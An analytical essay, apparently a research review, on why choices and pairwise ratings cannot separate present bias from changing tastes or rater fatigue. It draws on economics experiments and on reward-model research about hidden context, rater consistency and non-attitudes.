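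Dropping the top and bottom 10% of estimates leaves a range of 0.66 to 1.12 in the first round of the experiment and 0.69 to 1.14 in the second. Dropping only 5% at each end widens the first-round range to 0.43 to 1.17. The cutoffs are arbitrary, and some of the spread probably reflects imprecise estimates for individuals rather than shocks. But every range includes both considerable present bias and none at all.

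One could avoid this conclusion by assuming that shocks are negligible and that people simply differ in how present-biased they are. In that case, someone who cuts her work sharply in the first round should tend to do so again in the second. But the correlation between people's estimates in the two rounds was −0.08, and the data rule out anything above 0.15 with high confidence. Stable differences between people could therefore explain at most about 2% of the variation in revisions (0.15 squared). In the food-delivery study, which also had two sets of decisions, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences explain between 4% and 11%.

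Random error in people's choices would also lower these correlations. Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be the main reason in the work data, because people's planned and revised divisions of work were closely correlated (0.76 and 0.83). This argument is weaker than it looks, because when two measurements are that similar, the gap between them is small, and modest errors in each can account for much of it.

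The low correlations are also compatible with present bias. If everyone had a β of 0.9, everyone would be present-biased, but there would be no stable differences between people. The correlations do show that something other than a fixed personal trait drives most revisions, so shocks are probably large enough for the theorem to matter in practice.

### The case for revision designs

Economists' standard reply to the idea that changing tastes explain broken plans is that changes in taste should be random, but people's choices shift in a consistent direction. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2022), makes this argument with the example of thirsty people choosing between some juice and twice as much five minutes later. When the smaller amount was available immediately, 60% took it, but only 30% did when both amounts were delayed by another 20 minutes. It is hard to see why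 people's tastes would happen to change in this way.

The snack example shows that the reply's logic is flawed, because even perfectly random shocks can move most people in one direction, as long as the few who go the other way care more. Dean himself refers his students to Strack and Taubinsky at this point.

The argument is stronger when it draws on many studies together. People revise their plans toward immediate gratification when they choose snacks, films or how much work to do today. Strack and Taubinsky agree that this pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence or the result of researchers hiding studies that failed. Explaining it with shocks would require a separate story for each kind of choice, each producing a shift toward immediate gratification, whereas present bias explains them all. The pattern is therefore a good reason to believe that present bias exists, though it doesn't prove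 that β is below 1 in any given study and is little help in estimating how far below. Strack and Taubinsky recommend treating the evidence like a correlation, which can change one's mind somewhat without proving a cause.

Revision designs also have an advantage over asking people on one occasion about both near and distant dates. Sprenger (2015) points out in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* that most laboratory studies have done only the latter. Like Halevy, he regards asking twice as the clear test. He is right that a change of mind is necessary evidence of inconsistency, but the theorem shows that it isn't sufficient.

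A change of mind is stronger evidence against time consistency when less could have happened between the two choices. With no shocks at all, a single reversal would be enough to reject time consistency, so experimenters can strengthen a revision design by reducing the chance of news between the choices. Reddinger left only two days between them. Shocks also cannot easily explain why β was much lower in his study among people whose choice was certain to count than among people whose choice probably would not. If the two groups had similar weeks, they had similar shocks, and the difference in β must come from something else.

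### Demand for commitment

Researchers can also ask people whether they want to restrict their own later choices. In the work experiment, people who chose to be bound also tended to cut work, which is evidence that some people are present-biased and partly know it.

Choosing commitment does not reveal the value of β, however. Strack and Taubinsky repeated their analysis separately for people who chose to be bound and people who did not. Again leaving out the top and bottom 10%, they found that β in the first round could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.11 for those who did and from 0.73 to 1.13 for those who did not. Both ranges allow for strong present bias or none at all.

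Both kinds of answer are ambiguous because people have other reasons for giving them. A present-biased student who expects to be exhausted on some nights may refuse to be bound because she values flexibility more than self-control. A student who doesn't realize she is biased may also refuse. Carrera and colleagues (2022), cited by Strack and Taubinsky, found that some people accept commitment offers out of confusion or carelessness. A person with a β above 1, who gives too much weight to the future, is also inconsistent and might want to be bound. A weak link between inconsistency and demand for commitment is therefore unsurprising, and Sprenger reports that measured inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in that demand in the work experiment.

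Heidhues and Strack (2021) show in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that a present-biased person who fully understands her bias never wants an earlier deadline for a one-off task whose difficulty varies randomly from day to day. An earlier deadline would stop her from putting the task off, but it would also give her fewer chances of an easy day, and in their model she always prefers to keep those chances.

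### Pricing out

Rankings don't show how much people care, so the most direct solution is to measure it. Strack and Taubinsky call this pricing out. The experimenter picks something whose value to a person does not depend on her state, and asks how much of it she would give up to get the option she prefers.

They add money to the snack example. A week ahead, a person would pay $1 to have the healthy snack rather than the unhealthy one. On the day, she prefers the unhealthy snack by $1 with probability 0.8 and the healthy one by $5 with probability 0.2. The healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her on average. A time-consistent person's advance price must equal the average of her later prices, so her offer of $1 is inconsistent. If she had offered $0.20, the same choices would have been consistent. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires knowing the prices as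 well as the choices.

For this to work, three things must be true:

- the value of the snack and the value of the money simply add up, so that neither changes what the other is worth
- the person's state does not affect what money is worth to her
- the experimenter knows how her well-being rises with money, for instance in direct proportion when the sums are small

In the example, the money also arrives on the same later date whether she names her price in advance or on the day. Otherwise, her impatience for money would distort the comparison.

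The dollar figures show that the person is inconsistent, but calculating β also requires knowing how much of each snack's value she feels right away, as with taste, and how much comes later, as with health. Unpleasant work for later pay is simpler, because all the unpleasantness comes on the day of the work. On average, present bias makes people demand 1/β times as much pay on the day as they would in advance. With a β of 0.83, Augenblick and Rabin's experimental estimate, they would ask for about 20% more. Shocks raise the pay they demand on some days and lower it on others, but do not change the average.

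Strack and Taubinsky consider the three conditions plausible for that experiment and less so for the earlier one, in which people divided work between two dates. Work on the later date is also subject to shocks, so it is a poor benchmark. For this reason, the estimate of 0.83 deserves more confidence than the earlier 0.89, even though both come from similar tasks. People may also have shown little present bias over money in these experiments partly because their need for it changes less from week to week than their willingness to work.

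Work due in a year could replace money as the measure of value, since a person is unlikely to learn anything this week about how busy she will be then. Large sums of money would be a worse choice when the two questions are months apart, because someone who has lost her job in between may value a payment more than she expected to.

Hunger could also undermine the second condition. At the half-lives that Skrynka and Vincent found for money (90 days after eating and 40 after fasting), someone who values a snack at $3 in cash would give up $4 due in 30 days to get it if she had eaten, but $5.25 if she had fasted. The snack would seem to have become more valuable, when only the delayed money had lost value. The half-lives come from hypothetical choices, but they are a reason to check that whatever is used to measure value keeps its own value in the state under study.

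An experimenter could also obtain the missing information by recording the state itself, such as how hungry the person is and what she last ate, and asking her in advance what she would want in each state. If she says that she wants fruit even when she is hungry, but later takes the chocolate when she is hungry, her hunger does not justify the choice. This is a much stricter test than an ordinary revision design. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer have proposed using how long people take to decide, which is easier to collect and carries some information about strength of preference. Strack and Taubinsky compare this approach to their own use of prices.

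### Evidence from everyday behavior

Outside the laboratory, economists usually see even less. They rarely have a record of what people planned, and they do not see most of what changes from one day to the next.

Money troubles are an important example, as they were in Halevy's experiment. Sprenger cites research in Mali by Dean and Sautmann that linked people's measured patience to unexpected expenses, and research by Carvalho, Meier and Wang that linked apparent present bias to the timing of payday. But Meier and Sprenger found only limited correlations between changes in people's finances and changes in their measured preferences.

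Records of spending and saving can also fail to distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience. Dean explains that a standard model of saving has three unknowns: present bias (β), ordinary patience (δ), and how quickly extra spending loses its value. People's responses to changes in income and interest rates are enough to pin down only two. In one common version of the model, a present-biased saver behaves exactly like an ordinary impatient one. Blow, Browning and Crawford used purchases of several goods to develop a test for whether a shopper's choices fit present bias that she is aware of. But *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that choices can pass this test even when the model cannot explain them.

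The most familiar sign of present bias is leaving things until the last minute. Some economists have used it to estimate β, for example from data on when people file their taxes. Heidhues and Strack show that this can't work without strong assumptions. In their model, a person has a fixed number of days to finish a task, which is more of a nuisance on some days than on others. She might put it off because she is present-biased, but she might also be sensibly waiting for an easier day.

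They imagine two people with 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other has a β of 0.8 and is aware of it. For the second person, the nuisance of paying is usually smaller but varies more from day to day. On each of the 30 days, the two people's chances of paying, if they haven't already, differ by less than half a percentage point. If either reaches the last day without having paid, the chance of paying then is just over 73%. An economist who saw only the dates of their payments would find it very hard to tell them apart.

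This holds well beyond the example. Whatever a person's β, she becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches, because she has fewer days left to wait for. Heidhues and Strack prove that, conversely, any pattern in which the daily chance of acting never falls is compatible with any β, provided the person is either fully aware or completely unaware of her bias. An economist who assumes more present bias can always find a distribution of good and bad days that offsets it. Heidhues and Strack assume that every day's nuisance comes from the same distribution, which makes β easier to identify. If the distribution could change from day to day, any β could trivially explain any behavior.

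In practice, economists estimate present bias by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of daily payoffs, and the estimate depends on that shape. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias who had five days to finish a task, and gave a hypothetical economist the correct average and spread of the payoffs. If he also assumed the correct shape, he would estimate β at 1. With a normal distribution he would get 0.82, and with the "extreme value" distribution, which is popular because it is easy to work with, about 0.57. Some of the wrong shapes fit the data so well that he would have no reason to suspect a mistake. More data need not help, since in a variation where the true β was 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days increased.

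Filing dates alone don't show that people who file at the last minute are present-biased, though Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may well be a major cause. As with the snacks, prices would help. If the economist also knew how much a person would pay each day to keep the option of finishing later, he could see how fast that amount falls as the deadline approaches. It should fall quickly if she is waiting for an easy day, and more slowly if she is putting the task off.

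An observer would need many prices to estimate β. In the simulated case, with five days of data and δ known to be 1, β could still be anything from 0.82 to 1.28. With 20 days, the data determine β almost exactly, but only if the observer already knows δ. If δ is unknown, the observer cannot rule out a β of 0.84 for a person who has no present bias (β = 1).

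## What pairwise ratings can reveal in principle

A developer who trains a reward model usually sees only a label given at one moment, whereas an economist who runs a revision design sees both a plan and a later choice. But developers seem to have one advantage. Strack and Taubinsky's theorem relies on rankings not showing how much people care, while the Bradley-Terry model turns the share of labels an answer wins into a gap between scores. For example, an answer that wins 90% of labels leads by 2.2, and one that wins 56% leads by 0.24. Whether this gets around the economists' problem depends on what determines the size of the gap.

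Ratings can reveal everything a developer needs if the rater sees everything that matters, judges by a reward that never changes, and makes random errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a study of what goes wrong when raters see only part of what an AI system did, starts from this best case. With unlimited comparisons, the ratings determine the total reward of every course of action, apart from a constant that they all share, and therefore which course is best. Present-biased raters and tired raters both violate these assumptions, and the two can produce identical labels.

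### An easy answer and two kinds of rater

Suppose each answer has a value v now, because it is pleasant or easy to read, and a value w later, because it is correct or teaches the reader something. The rater is the user herself, so she experiences both. She judges an answer by

θv + βw

As in Amador and colleagues' model of saving, θ depends on the rater's state and β is her present bias. When she is tired, θ is higher because an answer that spares her effort is worth more to her.

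The student compares two answers to her statistics question. The easy one is better by 1 now and worse by 1.5 later, so its net advantage is θ − 1.5β.

| Rater | θ | β | Gap | Labels for the easy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, no present bias | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Rested, present-biased | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Tired, no present bias | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 56% |

The tired rater is right to prefer the easy answer, which is worth 0.25 more to her that night even when she gives the exam its full weight. For the present-biased rater, the easy answer is worth 0.5 less once the exam gets its full weight. A reward model trained on either rater's labels would give the easy answer the same advantage of 0.25, so the resulting assistant would serve the tired rater well and the present-biased rater badly. Any rater whose θ and β satisfy θ = 0.25 + 1.5β would give the same labels, including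 a somewhat tired and somewhat biased rater with a θ of 1.45 and a β of 0.8.

More labels on this pair of answers would only measure the 56% more precisely, and each new pair would bring its own unknown v and w. Suppose the developer knew that θ was 1 and that the easy answer was better by 1 now. The 56% would then imply that βw is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. That could mean a β of 0.5 and a later loss of 1.5, or no present bias and a later loss of only 0.75, in which case the easy answer is better overall. If the rater always gives her labels at the same moment, with v felt now and w felt later, halving β and doubling every w would leave every label unchanged, so labels on any number of pairs can determine only the product βw.

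A developer who could measure both v and w, for instance by testing how much students learn from each answer, could learn more from the ratings. Suppose that in a second pair the easy answer is better by 1 now and worse by only 1 later. The present-biased rater in the table would choose it 62% of the time and the tired rater 68%, so the developer could tell them apart. But the developer couldn't distinguish the present-biased rater from a tired rater whose θ is 2 and β is 1 and who judges less carefully, so that any difference in value produces half the gap in her labels. Her gaps are (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25 for the first pair and (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 for the second. These equal the present-biased rater's gaps, and the two raters would also match on every other pair.

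With known values, the developer can therefore work out only the ratio of θ to β, which is 2 for both of these raters. To separate θ from β, the developer would have to know how careful each rater was. Assuming that everyone is equally careful would be risky, since tired people may well make more mistakes.

Ordinary patience, δ, is just as hard to recover. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies raters who compare short stretches of behavior, such as a few moves by a delivery robot on a grid. The standard model adds up the rewards in each stretch, discounting later steps. But a language model's whole answer gets a single score, so there are no later steps to discount and every discount factor fits the labels equally well.

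### Labels from raters in different states

So far, each rater has been in a single state, and her labels have varied only because of random slips. These slips are useful to a developer, as Knox and colleagues show with a gamble. A safe option gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10, so the risk is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A rater who never slips always prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her labels on these outcomes can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. If a rater slips more often when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of her slips reveals how far apart they are.

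This works only if slips are the reason her labels vary. Suppose nobody has present bias (β = 1), but half the labels come from rested raters (θ = 1) and half from very tired raters (θ = 2.5). The gap is −0.5 for the rested raters, who choose the easy answer 38% of the time, and 1 for the tired raters, who choose it 73% of the time. Overall, the easy answer wins 55% of the labels, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.22, which describes neither group. A developer who assumed that all the raters were rested would infer a β of about 0.52 and conclude that they were strongly present-biased.

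In this example, the learned gap is close to the average of the two true gaps, which is 0.25. But a learned gap can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the short answer is worth 1 more to the student on four nights out of five. On the fifth night she has an exam the next morning, which she doesn't mention in her prompt, and the short answer is worth 5 less. On average it is worth 0.2 less, but she chooses it 73% of the time on ordinary nights and almost never before an exam. That comes to 59% overall, so the reward model scores the short answer 0.35 higher. A preference of 5 can't produce many more labels than a preference of 3, because with either one she picks the answer she prefers nearly every time.

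*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved a general version of this result. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is or which mistakes people tend to make. In its main example, a company trains an assistant to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, although the information matters far more to the few who need it than the inconvenience does to everyone else.

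"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" shows that when comparisons depend on hidden context, meaning factors the reward model doesn't see, a model trained on them ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is its average chance of being preferred to each of the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Even with unlimited comparisons, any method of turning them into scores will get the order of average values wrong for some combination of values and hidden contexts. The economists' problem therefore carries over to ratings, even though how often raters prefer an answer seems to measure how strongly they prefer it.

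Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the ranking is correct when the hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, independently of the others. That might describe a rater whose attention wanders, but not fatigue, which lowers the value of long answers much more than that of short ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same negative conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model. Skipping the reward model does not help because the labels never contained the missing information.

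A developer can sometimes detect that ratings depend on something the data doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where labels conflict. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% with both sets combined. The method thus detected that raters had followed two different instructions, although the models weren't given that information.

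Fatigue that comes and goes might make ratings inconsistent, but a present bias that every rater shares would push all the labels in the same direction, so the scores would look consistent.

Many raters may also have had no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) calculates how large that group could be, given anonymous labels from raters who must choose one of two answers. Its formula assumes that a rater with no preference picks at random. A 56% share for the easy answer could then come from a population in which 88% of raters have no preference and the other 12% all prefer the easy answer, since half of 88% plus 12% is 56%. The same share could also come from raters who all slightly favor the easy answer, or from a lasting split between 56% who always prefer it and 44% who always prefer the other. A developer might offer different people different answers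 if there is a split, but not in the other two cases.

### A small shift that more labels do not remove

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow the effect of a rater's state through the whole training process. The chance that an answer wins a label is, in their model, an average over the states that raters are in:

chance of winning = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the chance when raters are in their normal state, f is the fraction of labels that come from raters in some altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the chance. (This δ has nothing to do with patience.)

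Suppose two answers would normally split the labels evenly. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first answer, it will win 53% of the labels instead of 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this increases the gap between the two answers' scores from 0 to 0.12.

Collecting more labels does not correct a shift in the average. Random errors in both directions cancel out as the data grow, but a larger sample only estimates the shifted average more precisely. Developers may also have less information than the number of raters suggests. Raters often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material, so their states may rise and fall together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent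 raters. Such correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

The last stage of training can then magnify this shift. If λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and training reaches its optimum, a change of Δr in the gap between two answers multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by e^(Δr/λ). If Δr is 0.12 and λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. An assistant that was equally likely to give either answer would now give the favored one 77% of the time, even though the shift changed only three labels in a hundred. With a stronger penalty, such as a λ of 1, the odds would rise by only 13%.

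All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the effect in a real training process, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say. They are concerned with distress rather than tiredness, and suspect that raters who spend their days on disturbing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. But the public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, not from people who compare an assistant's answers. The most direct test would be to check whether individual raters' preferences drift as their exposure grows, but only the companies and their vendors have the necessary records. Developers usually check whether a reward model predicts labels held back from training, which would not detect the problem if the same strained raters had supplied those labels.

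A search for drift could detect a state that changes over a shift or a week, because the change leaves a pattern in the timing of labels. It would miss a constant present bias, which is already in p₀, so finding no drift would not rule that bias out.

### Inferring values from people who make mistakes

Researchers studied a closely related problem before assistants trained on ratings became common. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a person wants from what she does. Early methods assumed that people act optimally, apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues that a program built on this assumption would infer that a smoker who wants to quit simply likes smoking. The paper presents a program that estimates people's preferences and biases together.

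In their example, a person who discounts hyperbolically walks through a small town to find lunch. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later, much like v and w, so doughnuts can be tempting but worse overall. Once, she takes a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop to reach the vegetarian café. On two other walks, she ends up eating doughnuts. A program that ignored time inconsistency would infer that she prefers doughnuts, since she chose them more often. Their program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because a detour makes little sense for someone who doesn't expect to be tempted. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, but with so few people that is not reliably different from an even split.

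The detour, like the demand for commitment in the work experiment, is evidence about temptation that her choice of lunch alone would not provide. A label on a pair of answers doesn't include this kind of evidence. The program also had a limited list of explanations. It allowed for false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open. When people had no background information about the walker, they tended to prefer explanations of that kind, or a simple liking for one shop, to temptation. But the program could not represent a walker who was hungrier on some days than on others. An observer who allowed for hunger could explain the same walks to the doughnut shop without any bias.

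*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behavior into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how she turns wants into actions. It shows that if there are no limits on the possible explanations, any reward is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. If the student asks for the short answer, she may want it and be good at getting what she wants, she may want the full explanation and be reliably bad at getting it, or she may want nothing and ask out of habit. Even perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation could not rule any of these out.

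Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such ambiguity, fails too. The simplest explanations of any behavior include that the person wants to do exactly what she does and that she wants nothing. A realistic account of human biases is more complicated than either, and about as complicated as its opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and plans to thwart herself. They conclude that a program needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them.

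In practice, people can use common sense to dismiss absurd explanations, such as that the student is trying to thwart herself. Common sense helps much less in choosing between tiredness and temptation, because both are common experiences.

Skalse and Abate proved that the difficulty remains even if the developer knows exactly how a person discounts the future. Their results cover people who discount in any way other than at a steady exponential rate, and who choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. They consider several ways such people might handle their own inconsistency. In the gym example, someone who ignores her inconsistency buys the membership and then goes home. Someone who foresees it doesn't buy, and someone who can hold herself to her original plan buys and exercises.

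Take the person who ignores her inconsistency, with the same payoffs as before (−1, −16 and 30). Now imagine someone else who enjoys owning a membership (a payoff of 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). If both use the same discounting rule, they face the same comparisons:

| | Original person | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying, before she buys | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
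| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 |
| Value of going home | 0 | 0 |
| Total from buying and exercising, undiscounted | 13 | 0 |
| Total from buying and going home, undiscounted | −1 | 1 |

The other person plans from the start to go home, so her value of buying is just the 1. Both behave identically at every point, including how often they slip. But by their undiscounted totals, the original person should exercise and the other should go home. An observer who knew their discounting rule perfectly would still not know which of them to encourage to exercise.

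Skalse and Abate show that the gym example generalizes. In nearly every environment, for any reward a person might have, a different reward would produce the same behavior but imply a different best course of action for someone who discounts exponentially. The exception is when the person discounts the next step relative to the present by the same amount as the exponential discounter. The theorem is about observed actions rather than ratings, and it does not show that the alternative reward is at all likely. A developer who knew that exercise improves people's health could reject the second explanation, but would have to learn that from outside the data.

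### Assumptions that would separate the causes

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that labels can produce a useful assistant without measuring anyone's welfare. To treat a learned score as a measure of welfare, a developer needs either more data or assumptions about how people choose. Several proposals would supply some of the needed data or assumptions.

Economists often look for something that changes the future value of an option but not its present value. Two students might find an explanation equally tiring to read, but only one has an exam on the topic. If that student's labels favor the full explanation more, the difference reflects βw alone. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, analyze this strategy for people who make a series of choices and foresee their own present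 bias. Without such variation, any β and δ can explain the choices perfectly. Two suitable comparisons usually narrow β and δ to a limited number of pairs. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, had already found that even with a single discount factor, more than one value can fit the choices.

This helps less in practice than in theory. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely but not β or δ separately, because the two have almost the same effect on choices. They recommend using changes of mind or a demand for commitment instead. Ratings have a further disadvantage because they don't include a person's later decisions. In a series of choices, those decisions help show how much she values later outcomes. Without them, a developer would need another way to measure how much she values the exam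 compared with an evening's effort.

Other proposals try to measure the strength of a preference, or to find out which labels belong together:

- *Response times.* People take longer over close calls. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that a rater's leaning drifts toward one answer, at a speed equal to the gap, until it reaches a threshold. Under that assumption, labels and response times together reveal the gap directly, which lets a reward model adapt to new kinds of raters when labels alone would not.
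- *Longer rankings.* *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise labels cannot identify the different types of rater in a population, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Someone who ranks three answers in one sitting is probably in the same state throughout, so her ranking shows which preferences go together.
- *Repeated labels and a "no preference" button.* Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same rater twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting, and that letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference. Together with ordinary labels, these fix all three quantities in their model.

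None of these separates θ from β. Response times measure the whole gap, θv + βw, not its parts. They also don't solve the exam-night problem if the developer pools all the nights. Strong preferences produce quick answers and so count for less in the pooled estimate, which would still favor the short answer by 0.42 in that example.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that each rater has a stable type, so the interval between repeated labels also affects what they measure. A rater's fatigue will look like a lasting preference if she judges a pair twice in the same hour while tired, and like random noise if she judges it once when tired and once when rested.

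Knox and colleagues change the assumption about what raters judge. In their model, a rater compares how far each stretch of behavior falls short of the best possible one, rather than adding up its rewards. Unlimited labels then determine the best course of action even if the discount factor is unknown. But the rater has to recognize the best course when she sees it, taking full account of what comes later, so the model assumes she has no present bias, which is one of the two causes in question.

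Recording the rater's state would bring the developer closer to separating present bias from state-dependent preferences. If the student rates the same pair of answers once rested and once tired, βw is the same both times and drops out when the developer subtracts one gap from the other. With a β of 1, her gaps might be −0.5 and 0.25. The difference of 0.75 is the effect of fatigue, which the developer can find without knowing β, but β itself remains unknown. This works only if tiredness doesn't change how much she cares about the future. Skrynka and Vincent's results suggest that hunger does change this, and if fatigue did the same, the difference between the gaps would mix the two causes again.

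To find β, the developer also needs labels collected earlier, when both the effort and the exam are still in the future. β then multiplies both v and w. The rested, present-biased rater in the first table would have a gap of 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 in advance, so she would choose the easy answer 44% of the time instead of 56%. The tired rater would have the same gap of 0.25 at both times if she knew in advance exactly how tired she would be. If she didn't know, her advance label would depend on how tired she expected to be, and a change in her labels could again mean either present bias or an unusually tiring day.

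## What happens when raters judge the same answer twice

A developer can test how stable a rater's preferences are by showing her the same two answers again and comparing her labels. Researchers often skip this check. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, report that teams that collect labels often judge quality mainly by whether annotators agree with one another. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that existing benchmarks contain no data on how well human raters agree with themselves.

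### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They rated one answer much better or slightly better than the other, or the two about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

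The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, but it led the researchers to use only the strong preferences for their reward model.

Random slips of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes can explain agreement of 68%. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of picking her favorite answer each time she sees a pair. She will pick it twice 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and pick the other answer twice 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so her two labels will match 68% of the time. A reward model can still learn from her, because over many labels she picks her favorite about 80% of the time.

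How often people repeat a judgment also depends on what they are judging. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. One gave 61 of 80 hidden repeats the same label as before (76%), and the other gave 67 the same label (84%). In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings were highly stable, although different people agreed only moderately about overall similarity (a correlation of 0.47).

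### Near-identical ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two datasets that other researchers had collected. In PRISM, people scored an assistant's answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

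Both figures are imperfect measures of how consistently people rate the same answer. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the answers differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

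In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. In the other four, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. Raters ought to score those prompts differently, and many did. About 106 of the 240 large differences were in the direction they expected. On the three reworded pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

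### Ratings with no preference behind them

Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 44 were exact repeats, in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person saw an assistant reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no preference to report. The concept comes from research on public opinion. In a 1964 study, Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

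They classified another 14 cases (32%) as preferences the rater constructed on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which occurs to the rater first. In four cases the rater had probably misread the answer or misunderstood the task, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

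Besides present bias and a change of state, a rater's label may change because she has a non-attitude, meaning no preference between the two answers. In that case, however, an assistant can give her either one without harming her.

But the 57% is a share of only the repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also classified these repeats themselves, partly by asking whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. The classification therefore mostly reflects the subject of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a very unstable real preference could produce the same scores as a non-attitude.

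Their scheme also has no category for a rater whose condition changed between ratings. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and they treat low stability over time as the main sign of a non-attitude. Filtering for stability would therefore discard the labels of a student whose preference depends on how tired she is, even though each label was correct when she gave it.

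### Tired annotators

Hardly anyone records a rater's condition, so most evidence on annotators' fatigue comes from time stamps. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who spent about ten weeks labeling 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

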